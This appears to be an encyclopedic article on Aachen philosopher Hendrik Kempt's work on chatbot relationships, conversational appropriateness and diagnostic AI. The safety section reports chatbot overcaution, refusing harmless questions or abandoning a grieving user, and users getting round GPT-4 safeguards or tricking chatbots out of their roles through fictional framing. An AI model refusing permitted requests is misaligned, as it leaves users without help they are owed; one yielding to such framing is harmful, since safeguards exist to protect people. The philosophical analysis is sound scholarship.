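# Hendrik Kempt, philosopher of AI and applied ethics at RWTH Aachen

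## Career, collaborators and the debates Kempt joined

Hendrik Kempt is a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany, and works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Kempt writes mostly about chatbots, especially what social relationships people can have with them, and about software that helps physicians reach a diagnosis. Kempt wrote the books on technology without co-authors, but the journal papers are mostly joint work, much of it with Saskia Nagel, who holds Aachen's chair of applied ethics.

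### From master's degree to doctorate

Little is public about Kempt's student years. The author note to Kempt's *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI* lists an M.A. without naming the university, and past visiting scholar positions at the University of Southern California and Brown University without dates or hosts. When the book came out in September 2020, Kempt was a research associate in applied ethics at Aachen and had published an article on moral progress and AI in the *Yearbook of Practical Philosophy*.

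Kempt received a doctorate from Aachen in 2023 for *Ethical investigations of AI in medical diagnostics*, a dissertation of six papers with a common introduction and discussion. The papers cover second opinions from AI, physicians' disagreements with diagnostic software, the explainability of diagnoses, global standards for explainability, AI as a placebo, and AI as a judge of medical necessity. The university's catalogue lists Nagel and Sven Nyholm, a philosopher known for work on robots and human agency, as further contributors. They were probably the examiners, though the entry doesn't specify their roles. The entry also links the thesis to a joint research project funded by the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research, specifically to a subproject for surveys and interviews, but the abstract contains no survey results. In medical ethics, Kempt draws distinctions and proposes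 norms rather than reporting how physicians actually behave with such software.

Kempt stayed at Aachen as a postdoctoral researcher. In August 2026, the staff page of RWTH Aachen's chair of applied ethics (*Lehrstuhl für Angewandte Ethik*) still listed Kempt as one of four academic staff under Nagel.

### The books

The order of publication is unusual for a German academic career, since two monographs came before the doctorate and dealt with a different subject.

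| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *RuPaul's Drag Race and Philosophy* (co-editor, with Megan Volpert) | Philosophical essays on a television drag contest |
| 2020 | *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI* | Social relationships between people and chatbots |
| 2022 | *Synthetic Friends* | Friendship between people and machines |
| 2024 | *(Un)explainable Technology* | Whether and why technology must be explainable |
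| 2025 | *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI*, second edition | The same argument, with new chapters on large language models |

The second edition exists because the technology changed after the first. In 2020 most chatbots in daily use were narrow programs that matched a customer's question to a prepared answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. During training the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the developers adjust its internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. Further training then adapts this ability to answering requests. Because nobody writes the answers in advance, the chatbot can talk about nearly anything, but its makers cannot list beforehand what it will say.

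The second edition of Kempt's book about relationships with chatbots has two new chapters, one on the ethics of LLMs as a technology and one on LLMs as "relational technology". In the chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, Kempt predicts that LLM chatbots will be more socially relatable than any earlier technology. Kempt keeps the older argument about domestication, which compares giving chatbots a social place with the way people once gave one to domestic animals, but it now has to cover machines that talk far better than those it was devised for.

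### Collaborators

Nagel is Kempt's most frequent co-author. Kempt and Nagel wrote the 2022 paper on AI second opinions that opens the dissertation. They also wrote with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, then also at Aachen, on physicians who disagree with diagnostic software and on the standard of explanation that medical AI should meet. Heilinger has headed practical philosophy at the private university of Witten/Herdecke since October 2023, according to a curriculum vitae from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2025).

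Nils Freyer joined Kempt and Nagel for a 2022 paper on justice and explainability in healthcare, which starts from the fact that some regions have plenty of medical experts and others very few. Freyer and Kempt returned to unequal access in 2024 with Lars Klöser, in a paper on the ethics of using an LLM to produce easy-read texts, the simplified versions of documents that some people with disabilities or limited literacy need. Writing these texts takes trained specialists a long time, so people who depend on easy-read texts get little beyond the most necessary information.

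In *Towards a Conversational Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), Kempt, Alon Lavie and Nagel argue that a chatbot's utterances should be appropriate and not merely safe. Two of Kempt's earlier collaborators had also worked on appropriateness. Jacqueline Bellon, a philosopher of technology, worked at the University of Siegen from 2018 to 2021 on poliTE, a project on social appropriateness for artificial assistants, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Jacqueline Bellon*. Sebastian Nähr-Wagener wrote about the project with her. In 2021, Kempt, Bellon and Nähr-Wagener edited "Artificial Speakers", a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on the philosophical questions raised by talking machines. It is unclear whether Kempt took the term "appropriateness" from this circle, but its interest in manners, as distinct from harm, predates ChatGPT.

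In 2022, Kempt also co-edited collections on AI and responsibility with Niel Conradie and Peter Königs for the journals *Philosophy and Technology* and *Ethics and Information Technology*.

### Sustainable AI and climate damage

Two of Kempt's papers with Heilinger fall outside his work on chatbots and medicine. In one of them, *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal* (2023), Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel argue that people call AI applications sustainable too easily. The label makes a technology politically welcome, so its promoters have a motive to use it loosely. The paper starts from Aimee van Wynsberghe's distinction between AI for sustainability, which uses AI as a means to a sustainable end, and the sustainability of AI, which concerns what the technology itself consumes and damages. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel then divide each side into an environmental and a social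 part, so an assessment of an application has to cover its benefits and harms to both the environment and society.

An application that does well on one of the four is sustainable only in a "thin" sense. Calling it sustainable in the "thick" sense requires assessing all four together. A language model that helps people of different cultures understand each other might meet the social criterion but use a lot of energy.

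In part of the paper, Heilinger and colleagues reply to a widely cited estimate by Vinuesa and colleagues that AI could help achieve 90 per cent of the United Nations' environmental sustainable development goals, 70 per cent of the economic ones and 82 per cent of the social ones. They point out that progress on one goal can undo progress on another. For example, an AI system for protecting biodiversity might recommend clearing settlements where people have lived for generations, which would raise the environmental score but leave the people without their homes. They also point to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency lowers a price and so increases consumption. If software makes car engines more fuel-efficient, driving becomes cheaper and people may drive more.

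The argument from conflicting goals is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The rebound argument works only if the rebound is large enough to cancel the saving. If an engine burns a fifth less fuel per kilometre, total consumption stays the same only if people drive a quarter more, and whether they do has to be measured. The paper's most far-reaching claim is that thick sustainability may be difficult or even impossible for AI to reach in an economy that depends on permanent growth. This claim is more about growth than about AI, so it would apply to most other industries too.

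The second paper concerns the Loss and Damage Fund, an international fund for vulnerable countries that climate change has harmed. Affluent countries, many of them historical polluters, supply most of the money. *Loss and Damage, and Addressing Structural Injustice in the Climate Crisis* (Heilinger, 2024; dated 2025 in Kempt's publication list) argues that the payments are compensation for past and continuing structural injustice, not only an act of solidarity, and that the fund should therefore also tackle the unequal distribution of advantages and power behind the harm. This matters in practice because a donor decides how much to give, whereas a party that owes compensation faces a claim from those it is owed to. The paper draws on relational egalitarianism, a theory on which equality depends on how people stand towards one another as well as on how much each of them has. Despite the shared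 word "relational", this is a theory of justice among people and implies nothing about machines.

### Decision support and the responsibility gap

A decision support system (DSS) is software that helps a physician decide. The systems Kempt writes about do this by proposing a diagnosis. A physician might give the system a scan or laboratory values, and it returns the condition that best fits the patterns in its training data. Kempt separates three ways of judging such a system. As an assistant, it should make up for human limitations, and it may also allow decisions that nobody could make before. As a replacement, it succeeds when it does better than human physicians on the same task. The third way is to consider how its presence affects medical practice, including the norms between doctor and patient. A system can do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, software that is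 more accurate than specialists may still leave a patient with nobody able to talk through the result.

A DSS also raises the problem of the responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to an outcome and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the gap in a 2004 article on learning machines. He started from the familiar condition that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. With a conventional machine, somebody usually meets this condition. If a factory press injures a worker, either the manufacturer built it badly or the operator misused it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on the data it has processed, sometimes including data from after the sale, so neither programmer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case. The machine cannot take the blame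 either, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it. On Matthias's account, a society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

There are two obvious objections. A hospital that installs a system with a known error rate cannot foresee which patient will get the wrong diagnosis, but it does foresee that some will, and one can hold it responsible for accepting that risk. And the law often makes someone pay for damage without proof of fault, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Together these objections narrow the responsibility gap considerably, but they leave the individual case unresolved. Suppose the software classifies a tumour as harmless and the physician, who cannot inspect how it reached that result, accepts it. The developer never saw this patient, and the physician relied on a tool that is right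 more often than most colleagues are. It is hard to say that either did wrong, yet the patient reasonably wants someone to answer for the mistake.

The problem remains even when a physician has authority over the software. According to Kempt, physicians who reach a different diagnosis from the machine face a double challenge, because the machine's diagnosis counts as evidence and they need grounds for rejecting it that they may not have readily available. This gives them a strong incentive not to use their formal authority over the diagnosis.

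### Whether standing rests on properties or relations

The debate behind the chatbot books is about moral standing, or whether a being matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it and not merely damage it. On the traditional view, a being has moral standing if it has a relevant inner property, usually consciousness or the capacity to suffer. To find out whether a machine has standing, one decides which property matters and then checks whether the machine has it.

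Philosophers disagree about which feature is decisive, and it is doubtful whether anyone can check for it in machines, since a system that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about pain whether or not it feels any. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, describe the relevant properties as "epistemically inaccessible" in computational systems. They also see a practical problem, because millions of people form lasting emotional bonds with chatbots, while no regulatory instrument distinguishes such a bond from the ordinary use of a tool.

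The philosophers of technology David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh take a relational approach, on which a machine's moral and social standing depends on how people relate to it and not on its inner properties. Farzulla (2025) summarises Coeckelbergh's version as one that evaluates entities by how they appear and function within relationships. Much of the approach's appeal comes from how people treat animals. People take a dog into the family without first examining its nervous system. They name it, live with it and grieve for it, but they do not treat pigs this way, although the two animals do not differ much in what they can feel.

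A defender of properties can use the same example to argue the opposite. If pigs suffer as dogs do, treating them differently is a prejudice, and a theory that bases moral standing on existing relationships gives us no means of criticising it. The problem is worse with people, because under such a theory a society would lower a minority's moral standing by shunning it. A relational philosopher can answer that relationships can also be criticised as cruel or exclusionary, but must then say by what measure, and the most obvious measure is the suffering of the excluded. The difficulty of detecting consciousness makes it hard to use as a test but doesn't make it irrelevant. Someone who bases moral standing on properties can still act on probabilities, giving a machine more protection the more likely it is to feel something.

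Kempt takes the relational side and, in the chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, calls this position similar to Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's. Kempt thinks it defuses many of the issues behind the debate on robot rights. If standing follows from relationships, nobody has to settle whether a chatbot is conscious before deciding how to treat it. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, pairs Kempt with the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that consistent behaviour is all anyone has to go on in human friendship and so should suffice for robots too. Danaher's argument is compatible with the relational approach, but it is about evidence, so a reliable test for inner states would undermine it. Such a test would not affect a thoroughgoing relational approach, which does not base standing on inner states.

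## What place chatbots should have and what they may say

If a machine's standing depends on how people relate to it, there is still the question of what that relationship should be. In *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI*, Kempt proposes a social category for chatbots distinct from both tools and people. His later work with Lavie and Nagel is about how a speaker in such a category should talk. The two subjects are related because what someone may say in a conversation depends a good deal on their role in it, which is why a doctor, a stranger and a sister can't all give the same advice.

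### A second domestication

Kempt opens the book with children who effortlessly treat a robot as respectfully as they would a real animal. The argument then begins with social categories in general. A person is a colleague because they work with others who treat them as one, not because of anything inside them, and the label changes what each side can expect. In the abstracts on PhilPeople, Kempt calls social relationships "embedded and consequential" and rejects essentialism about social categories, the idea that each has a fixed nature determining who can belong. People make these categories by applying them and acting on them, so they can also extend them.

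Kempt cites domestic animals as evidence that people have given non-humans a place in society before. A sheepdog has a job, a name and a claim to be fed, though nobody mistakes it for a human being. Kempt (2021) calls domestication a "social technique". Kempt also argues from digitisation that an AI system doesn't need a body to have such a place, since much of social life now happens between people who aren't in the same room.

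Kempt argues against treating chatbots as if they were people, because he thinks the drawbacks of anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into other things, outweigh its advantages. He also rejects the idea that people relate to machines through mental states or a gendered appearance. For instance, a chatbot with a woman's name and a cheerful manner encourages users to expect things that a woman could give them but software can't. Kempt instead places chatbots in a new category, comparable to the one that domestication created for animals.

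Kempt argues that chatbots bring uncertainty into human conversation and that giving them a recognised status would reduce it. Somebody who complains through a company's website may not know whether a person is answering, whether an apology means anything or whether a promise binds the company. With a settled understanding of what a chatbot is, people would know some of this in advance.

The comparison with animals shows that societies can make room for new kinds of members, but it is a much weaker guide to whether or how they should. Domestication was slow, and the animals changed along with their keepers, whereas a company can change a chatbot for all its users overnight. Chatbots also have manufacturers that earn more as users grow more attached to them, and dogs do not. Kempt doesn't endorse every kind of relationship, and he accepts that human-centred design, which starts from users'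 needs, puts some limits on the relational approach. Much depends on those limits when the chatbot is a commercial product.

Applied to robot rights, the approach shifts attention from the machine to the people around it. A care home deciding whether residents may hit a companion robot can ask what the robot does for them and how the hitting affects others in the room. Kempt also proposes regarding conversational AI systems as "digital persons" to explain responsibility and blame. The term is in tension with the warning against anthropomorphism unless "person" has only its thin legal meaning, which also covers companies. Even then, it would be more useful for explaining why a customer blames the chatbot than for settling who has to pay.

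Kempt expects social tension between "robophobes" and "robophiles", and wants supporters of the relational approach to argue for it in public, as the animal rights movement did for its cause. The precedent is awkward because that movement won much of its support by pointing to what animals feel, the kind of inner property Kempt wants to leave out of the discussion.

In the chapters added for the 2025 edition, Kempt expects LLMs to change how people communicate and work, as well as the norms of interactions such as customer service. The new chapter on relationships uses the concept of positionality, taken from the work on speech, which means that a chatbot has a defined default role in conversation and that norms for its speech follow from this role. The concept matters more to the book now than in 2020 because LLM chatbots easily pass for people, which makes it harder to treat them as the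 separate category Kempt wants.

### Synthetic friends and their critics

Kempt (2022) makes a similar argument about friendship in *Synthetic Friends*. The philosophical concept of friendship is thousands of years old, and technology has since made new forms of friendship possible between people around the world. Kempt concludes that philosophers should re-examine the concept instead of judging machines by the old one. A synthetic friend is a machine with which a person has a distinct, non-human kind of friendship, and Kempt argues that such a friendship can contribute to a good life.

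In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that nobody can be friends with an AI agent because nobody can sensibly be a friend *to* one. They take this approach because defenders can grant the usual objection, that a chatbot doesn't care about its user, and reply that people often care about things that don't care back. Friendship in its central sense, as they describe it, requires mutual care, knowledge on both sides that the care exists, and some shared life. A friend wants the other's good for the other's sake, so a vet who treats animals well purely for the money isn't their friend, even if the care is good.

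Caring in this way makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger explain this by comparing a car with a camel. Both have working parts, and things can be good or bad for both, as clean oil is good for the car and cacti are good for the camel. But what is good for the car depends on what people want cars for. A camel's heart and lungs serve to keep the camel alive, and a vet can understand them without knowing that anyone rides camels. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like the car in this respect. Someone can be very fond of a car, restore it and refuse to drive it, but it would hardly make sense to look after it for *its* sake, with no interest in its beauty, history or use.

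Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot's character is a tool, like its software, because its makers shaped its personality to serve human needs. They are responding to the objection that users befriend the character and not the software. Their example is Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made Lamentbot cheerful, the character would be better off, but the product would be broken. They apply this argument to Replika, a companion chatbot whose maker, Luka, disabled erotic role-play in early 2023. One user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". In their view, it made sense for users to be upset at what they had lost, but not to worry that the chatbot had been harmed.

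Users' feelings of love are also not enough for friendship. Caring, like fear, involves taking something to be true. If someone insists they are terrified of a water bottle while agreeing that it is harmless, their heart is racing, but what they feel is not quite fear. Similarly, according to Lott and Hasselberger, a user who knows what a chatbot is can feel strongly attached to it but cannot care for it as a friend.

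Lott and Hasselberger name as opponents Kate Darling, Nancy Jecker and Helen Ryland, who all defend some form of friendship or valuable relationship with robots. Their argument also applies to Kempt, and calling the friendship "synthetic" is not enough to escape it. Jecker had also proposed a separate category, "e-friendship", in which affection is one-way, and Lott and Hasselberger object that people can feel affection for a stapler. Kempt therefore has to explain what makes the new relationship a kind of friendship and not just a strong attachment. The comparison with domestication shows only that a society can create a new social category, not that something without any welfare can be a friend. Darling also likens robots to pets, but a dog has a good of its own, which is partly why Lott and Hasselberger accept genuine friendship with animals.

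The objection is weakest where it separates things that have a good of their own from things that don't. Lott and Hasselberger don't think that breeding dogs to be gentle companions turns them into tools, because dogs are living beings. Their argument therefore has to rest on whether a thing is alive, rather than on whether somebody made it for a purpose. They admit that they have no full account of what having a good of one's own requires, and they leave open whether societies and works of art have one. They also limit their claim to current AI systems. An artificial system that maintained itself by its own activity would be harder to classify.

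John Danaher argues that behaviour, or "certain consistent performances", is the only evidence of friendship. Alexander Prvulovich replies, in the prize essay that the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI published in 2025, that people also know what lies behind a performance. An audience doesn't take an actor's grief for real, however good the acting, because it knows that it is watching a play. He argues that knowing how language models work should have a similar effect. Even if this reply fails, Danaher's argument concerns whether a robot can be a friend to us. It doesn't answer Lott and Hasselberger's objection, because Lamentbot performs misery flawlessly when it is working well.

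Prvulovich finds a similar appeal to behaviour in a chapter that the essay credits to Kempt, "Human–AI Friendship: An Optimistic Account" (2025). There Kempt adds that the philosophical dispute over the concept of friendship is largely irrelevant to people who already regard an AI as their friend. Prvulovich objects that one side's experience can't settle whether a friendship exists, since that side may be wrong, as Othello was about Iago. The objection is right about the concept, but Kempt's remark still has some force as a point about people's lives, because the comfort a user gets from a chatbot, or the dependence on it, is real whatever philosophers call the relationship. Lott and Hasselberger themselves allow that companion chatbots may benefit some people, though they fear that a friend with no needs trains its users to think mainly about themselves. Finding out whether it does will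 take long-term studies of users rather than conceptual analysis.

Other philosophers disagree about how broadly to define friendship. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) adopt a more flexible concept, under which chatbots can already qualify as friends. In *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) denies that existing robots meet the conditions of mutual love and mutual recognition, and calls some human–robot relationships "quasi-friendships", apparent but not real. Kempt may have the same relationships in mind but claims that they are a real kind of friendship, and this claim still needs the most argument.

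### The case against safety as the only standard

In *Appropriateness is all you need!*, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) ask what a general-purpose chatbot may and may not say. They describe the chatbots of early 2023, mainly ChatGPT and its version in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Kempt wrote the text, with contributions from Nagel and from Lavie of Carnegie Mellon University and the translation company Unbabel. *Towards a Conversational Ethics of Large Language Models* is the later journal version.

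Kempt and colleagues use LaMDA, a Google chatbot that preceded ChatGPT, to show how developers set standards. Google paid people to judge whether its replies made sense, were specific to the conversation, were interesting and had facts supported by outside sources. A chatbot could do well on all of these while being rude and using slurs. The only moral standard was "safety", which meant avoiding harm, unjust effects on disadvantaged groups, harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. Kempt and colleagues call the underlying assumption, that a chatbot is acceptable once its outputs are safe, "safety-normativity".

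One of Kempt and colleagues' objections is that users can get round the safeguards. Training may hide a chatbot's dangerous ability without removing it, just as a hammer that is safe in normal use is still dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and users broke through its safeguards within days. They advise developers to assume that users can reach anything a system hasn't made wholly inaccessible.

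Placing more restrictions on what chatbots may say leads to the opposite fault, which Kempt and his co-authors call "milquetoasting" after a timid comic-strip character. ChatGPT would not say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have, although the question contains the answer, because it avoided all comment on presidents' personal features. An over-restricted chatbot may also drop a conversation over one suspect word in a sentence the user only wants translated. Such blandness would harm some people more than others. For example, a model that avoided every delicate topic could do little for readers of easy-read texts, who already have little to choose from.

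These complaints are about chatbots from one period, and better training can stop a chatbot from refusing a tautology. A further objection applies however good the model is. A safety test only sorts answers into safe and unsafe, so it can't rank two safe answers or require anything of a speaker beyond avoiding harm, though human conversation requires more.

### Three forms of appropriateness

Kempt and colleagues propose to judge chatbots by appropriateness instead, and divide it into three forms.

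**Technical-discursive appropriateness** means following the rules that make conversation possible: not contradicting oneself, giving reasons, marking what is uncertain, and admitting when one has run out of arguments. Kempt and his co-authors refer to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims are rules of this kind that speakers follow without stating them. These norms govern how someone takes part in a conversation and place almost no limits on what they say.

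**Social appropriateness** means following the customs of a culture or group in what one says and how one says it. In parts of the United States "How are you?" is a greeting, while in Germany it usually calls for a sincere answer. A slur can be a friendly greeting within a subculture but an insult outside it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kinds rated highly. Kempt and colleagues think this has taught chatbots the manners of corporate America. They want companies to publish the social norms they train for and let the public debate them, because people may pick up habits from the machines they talk to.

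**Moral appropriateness** covers what speakers owe each other regardless of context. It includes the duty not to harm and duties to act. A chatbot should object to a racist remark even if nobody from the insulted group will see it, and it should not exploit a user's inclinations to the user's disadvantage.

Kempt and colleagues thought that if a user told a chatbot of the time that they were grieving for a grandmother who had just died, it might end the conversation to avoid saying anything unsafe. Their evidence was anecdotal reports from Reddit users that chatbots had ended conversations over logic puzzles, apparently mistaking them for homework. Ending the conversation would pass a safety test, since it involves no slur, false claim or risky advice. A list of bereavement services or a few kind words would also pass. But most people would call a person who walked away at that moment insensitive,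 and Kempt and colleagues apply the same norm to the chatbot, which they think owes the user some encouragement or an offer of help.

Each form of appropriateness concerns a different part of the reply. A chatbot that breaks off commits a technical-discursive fault because it fails to respond to what the user said. Customs about death affect the tone, for example whether a religious phrase would console or offend. The moral norm requires the chatbot to acknowledge the grief, but it also forbids misrepresentation, which rules out some of the warmest replies, such as claiming to remember losing its own grandmother.

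Kempt and colleagues anticipate the objection that abandoning a grieving person is itself a harm, which a good safety test would catch. They reply that this stretches the concept of harm and would still not supply all the standards a chatbot needs. The dispute is partly about how to define harm, but even a broad definition doesn't help in choosing between two harmless condolences when one is clumsy and the other well judged.

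### Fiction and the default role

Whether a statement is appropriate depends on context, and a user can invent the context. A chatbot that helps with a murder mystery has to describe violence, and one that writes stories has to write characters who lie. A user could then ask for a "story" in which a character denies the Holocaust persuasively. Kempt and colleagues concede that most statements could count as appropriate in a suitable fictional frame, and that their standard therefore shares a weakness with the one they reject.

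Kempt and colleagues respond with three requirements: positionality, acceptability and value alignment (PAVA). Positionality gives the chatbot a point of view and a default role, which it has before anyone asks it to play another. LaMDA's developers, by contrast, had tested whether it stayed consistent in whatever role it was playing. Positionality may also include refusing certain roles. The default role should not be one that belongs to humans. They aim to widen the rules of conversation to include "chatbots as chatbots", which is another form of the 2020 book's new social category. They add that a chatbot can have such a position without having moral standing.

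Acceptability is about which risks one can reasonably ask people to bear, and the more widespread a technology is, the lower its risks should be. It also applies to what users ask for. Safety testing covers what the chatbot produces, but some requests are unacceptable in themselves, and a participant in a conversation can refuse them for that reason. Value alignment, the third requirement, means that the system serves the purposes and values it ought to serve, which presupposes some agreement on what those are.

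It is doubtful that this fully solves the problem of fiction. Their own example is a request to describe the storming of the United States Capitol on January 6, 2021 through the eyes of a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory. A novelist and a propagandist might both want this, and they could send the same words. A chatbot whose default role is writing assistant would write the text for both, and one with a stricter role would refuse both. Acceptability can separate the two requests only if the chatbot learns something about their purpose, and people can lie about that. Developers would also have to train the role into the model much as they train in its safeguards, so a prompt that defeats one may defeat the other.

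Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the failure in similar terms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They think LLMs already understand a good deal of common sense and can follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would, for example. On their account, when a user tricks such a system, it has in effect forgotten which role it is meant to play. This supports Kempt and colleagues' view that the role is central, but it also means that users can trick a chatbot out of its role.

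Leibo and colleagues see appropriateness as an often arbitrary social construction that communities uphold through approval and disapproval, and that can also stabilise bad behaviour. Kempt and colleagues, by contrast, include a moral form of appropriateness that doesn't vary with context, so they can criticise a community whose customs are cruel. Their theory also requires a "relative consensus" on what role chatbots should have, whereas Leibo and colleagues believe that societies hold together despite lasting disagreement and suspect that aiming for alignment lets one group impose its values on others. If Leibo and colleagues are right, people may not agree on a single default role for every user of a general-purpose chatbot, and separate roles for separate uses would be easier to agree on.

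Kempt and colleagues suggest testing chatbots against this standard with challenge sets, collections of deliberately hard cases that researchers first proposed for machine translation. A useful set would include replies that are safe but inappropriate, such as the one to the grieving user. Kempt and colleagues didn't build a set, and much of the difficulty would be choosing who decides the right answers, because raters from one country would reintroduce the narrow manners criticized in the paper.

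Kempt and colleagues also doubt that the chatbot is always the right thing to align. In 2023 general-purpose chatbots had no clear purpose, and the goals of the companies that released them seemed to conflict with those of an overwhelmed public. They suggest that "AI company alignment" might be the more relevant problem. They still expect the public to make concessions, as it did when cars arrived and people had to renegotiate the use of the street. Pedestrians lost most of the road then, which is a reason to settle the role of chatbots before people get used to the one their makers gave them.

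## When a doctor and a diagnostic AI disagree

In his medical papers, Kempt also asks what role a machine should have, here alongside a physician who remains responsible for the patient. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) examine the proposal that a decision support system (DSS) should give the second opinion instead of another doctor. The paper appeared online in December 2021 and in print in 2022.

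### Why a machine is not a peer

Kempt and Nagel distinguish second opinions by what prompts them. A patient may ask for one because they distrust the diagnosis or doubt the treatment. A physician who is unsure may ask a colleague, often informally. In some cases the rules require one. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a second expert checks the first one's diagnosis, because doctors often differ and errors have serious consequences. A false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy or even an amputation, and a missed tumour delays treatment. The second doctor must always examine the case as carefully as if nobody had looked at it before.

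Because of this equal care, a conflict between the two doctors is a peer disagreement, meaning one between people equally competent to judge the same evidence. Kempt and Nagel adopt the equal weight view from epistemology, on which a peer's contrary opinion counts for as much as one's own and should lower one's confidence. The physician in charge therefore can't dismiss the colleague's opinion without justification. But the two can discuss the case. One might point to a shadow on the scan and the other explain it as scar tissue, and if neither persuades the other, they can order another test.

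Kempt and Nagel have in mind systems that produce a complete diagnosis, not those that only supply information. Such a system may be very accurate, but it finds correlations in its training data and gives no reasons that a colleague could challenge. Techniques such as LIME show which features of the input mattered most to a result. According to Kempt and Nagel, physicians still have to use their own medical assumptions to interpret these features as reasons, so the technique doesn't supply an independent argument. A good track record doesn't supply one either, because being right nine times in ten doesn't explain why the system would be right about this patient.

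A physician who disagrees with diagnostic software is in a worse position than one who disagrees with a colleague. Ignoring the software would defeat the purpose of using it as a check, but no argument will change its output, and adjusting its settings until the answer looks sensible would only confirm what the physician already believed. The burden of proof moves to the physician, who can neither confirm the software's diagnosis nor explain what is wrong with it. This leaves a responsibility gap.

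Kempt and Nagel argue against simply following whichever side is more accurate, because this decides the disagreement without resolving it, and because nobody could answer for the mistakes if physicians stopped making their own diagnoses. Braun and colleagues propose treating the software's output as one more piece of evidence to weigh, since diagnoses are uncertain anyway, and deny that any burden shifts. Kempt and Nagel object that one could say the same of human second opinions, which doctors in fact treat as diagnoses of equal standing. This objection is not very strong. A colleague can argue with the doctor as well as provide evidence, while software, on Kempt and Nagel's own account, can only provide evidence. Kempt and Nagel also treat the software's output as evidence themselves whenever it agrees with the physician.

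### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose the rule of disagreement, under which a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the software contradicts their diagnosis. If the software confirms the diagnosis, nobody needs to do anything further. This limits the software to routine checks that don't require it to give reasons, and leaves the cases where reasons matter to people.

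They compare this to a case where a colleague gives a contrary diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They argue that we wouldn't let the first physician simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The example makes a good case for asking someone else, though perhaps for a different reason. The first physician was responsible for the final diagnosis all along, and the colleague's death removed the chance to question them.

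Kempt and Nagel don't expect the rule to erode physicians' skills, since physicians still make the first diagnosis and settle the conflicts. They worry more about over-reliance, which they compare to drivers trusting an autopilot to do more than it was designed to do. A physician could let the software diagnose first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post for the journal, they suggest a technical remedy, a system that only reacts to a physician's diagnosis, and also appeal to professional ethics.

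Experiments suggest that the technical remedy is the safer of the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Later experience may not correct this deference to AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that the two groups were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

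The rule also removes some of the benefits people expect from the technology. If software may only check a diagnosis, it can't save the physician the work of making one, and it is of no use where there are no physicians. Kempt and Nagel accept the first drawback and address the second by limiting the rule to places that have doctors. Elsewhere, if laypeople could use a diagnostic system, the need for some medical care would outweigh the concern about responsibility.

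### Whether agreement needs a reason too

The rule treats agreement between doctor and AI as unproblematic. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion by coincidence or for incompatible reasons, and they can find out whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. A doctor can't do this with opaque software. Jongsma and Sand conclude that, by the rule's own logic, a second physician would have to look at the agreements too, and diagnosis would take longer than it did without the software.

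The following example tests the objection with numbers invented for this reference. A physician and an AI each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients. The physician is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 90%. If their errors are independent, the physician is also wrong in 15% of the AI's 100 errors, so both are wrong in 15 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong diagnosis in these 15 cases, and the rule lets them pass. But the same patients may well be difficult for both physicians and software to diagnose, so the second column assumes that both are wrong in 60 cases.

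| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 810 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 90 |
| Only the physician right | 85 | 40 |
| Both wrong, so the error passes | 15 | 60 |
| Conflicts sent to a second physician | 220 | 130 |

The physician alone is wrong in 15% of cases. When the AI agrees, the chance of error falls to about 2% if their errors are independent (15 of 780) and 7% if they share errors (60 of 870). Kempt and Nagel are therefore right that agreement justifies more confidence. How much more depends on how often the errors coincide, which, as Jongsma and Sand point out, nobody can tell from a single case. A hospital could easily be misled, because the AI in the second column sends 90 fewer cases to a second doctor and so seems to save more work, but in doing so it lets 45 more errors through.

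However, Jongsma and Sand's conclusion would require a lot of extra work. A second physician would have to review 780 agreements to find 15 errors, or 870 to find 60. Reviewing a random sample of agreements would reveal the rate of shared errors with much less work. It would justify trusting agreement in general, but Jongsma and Sand want a justification for each case.

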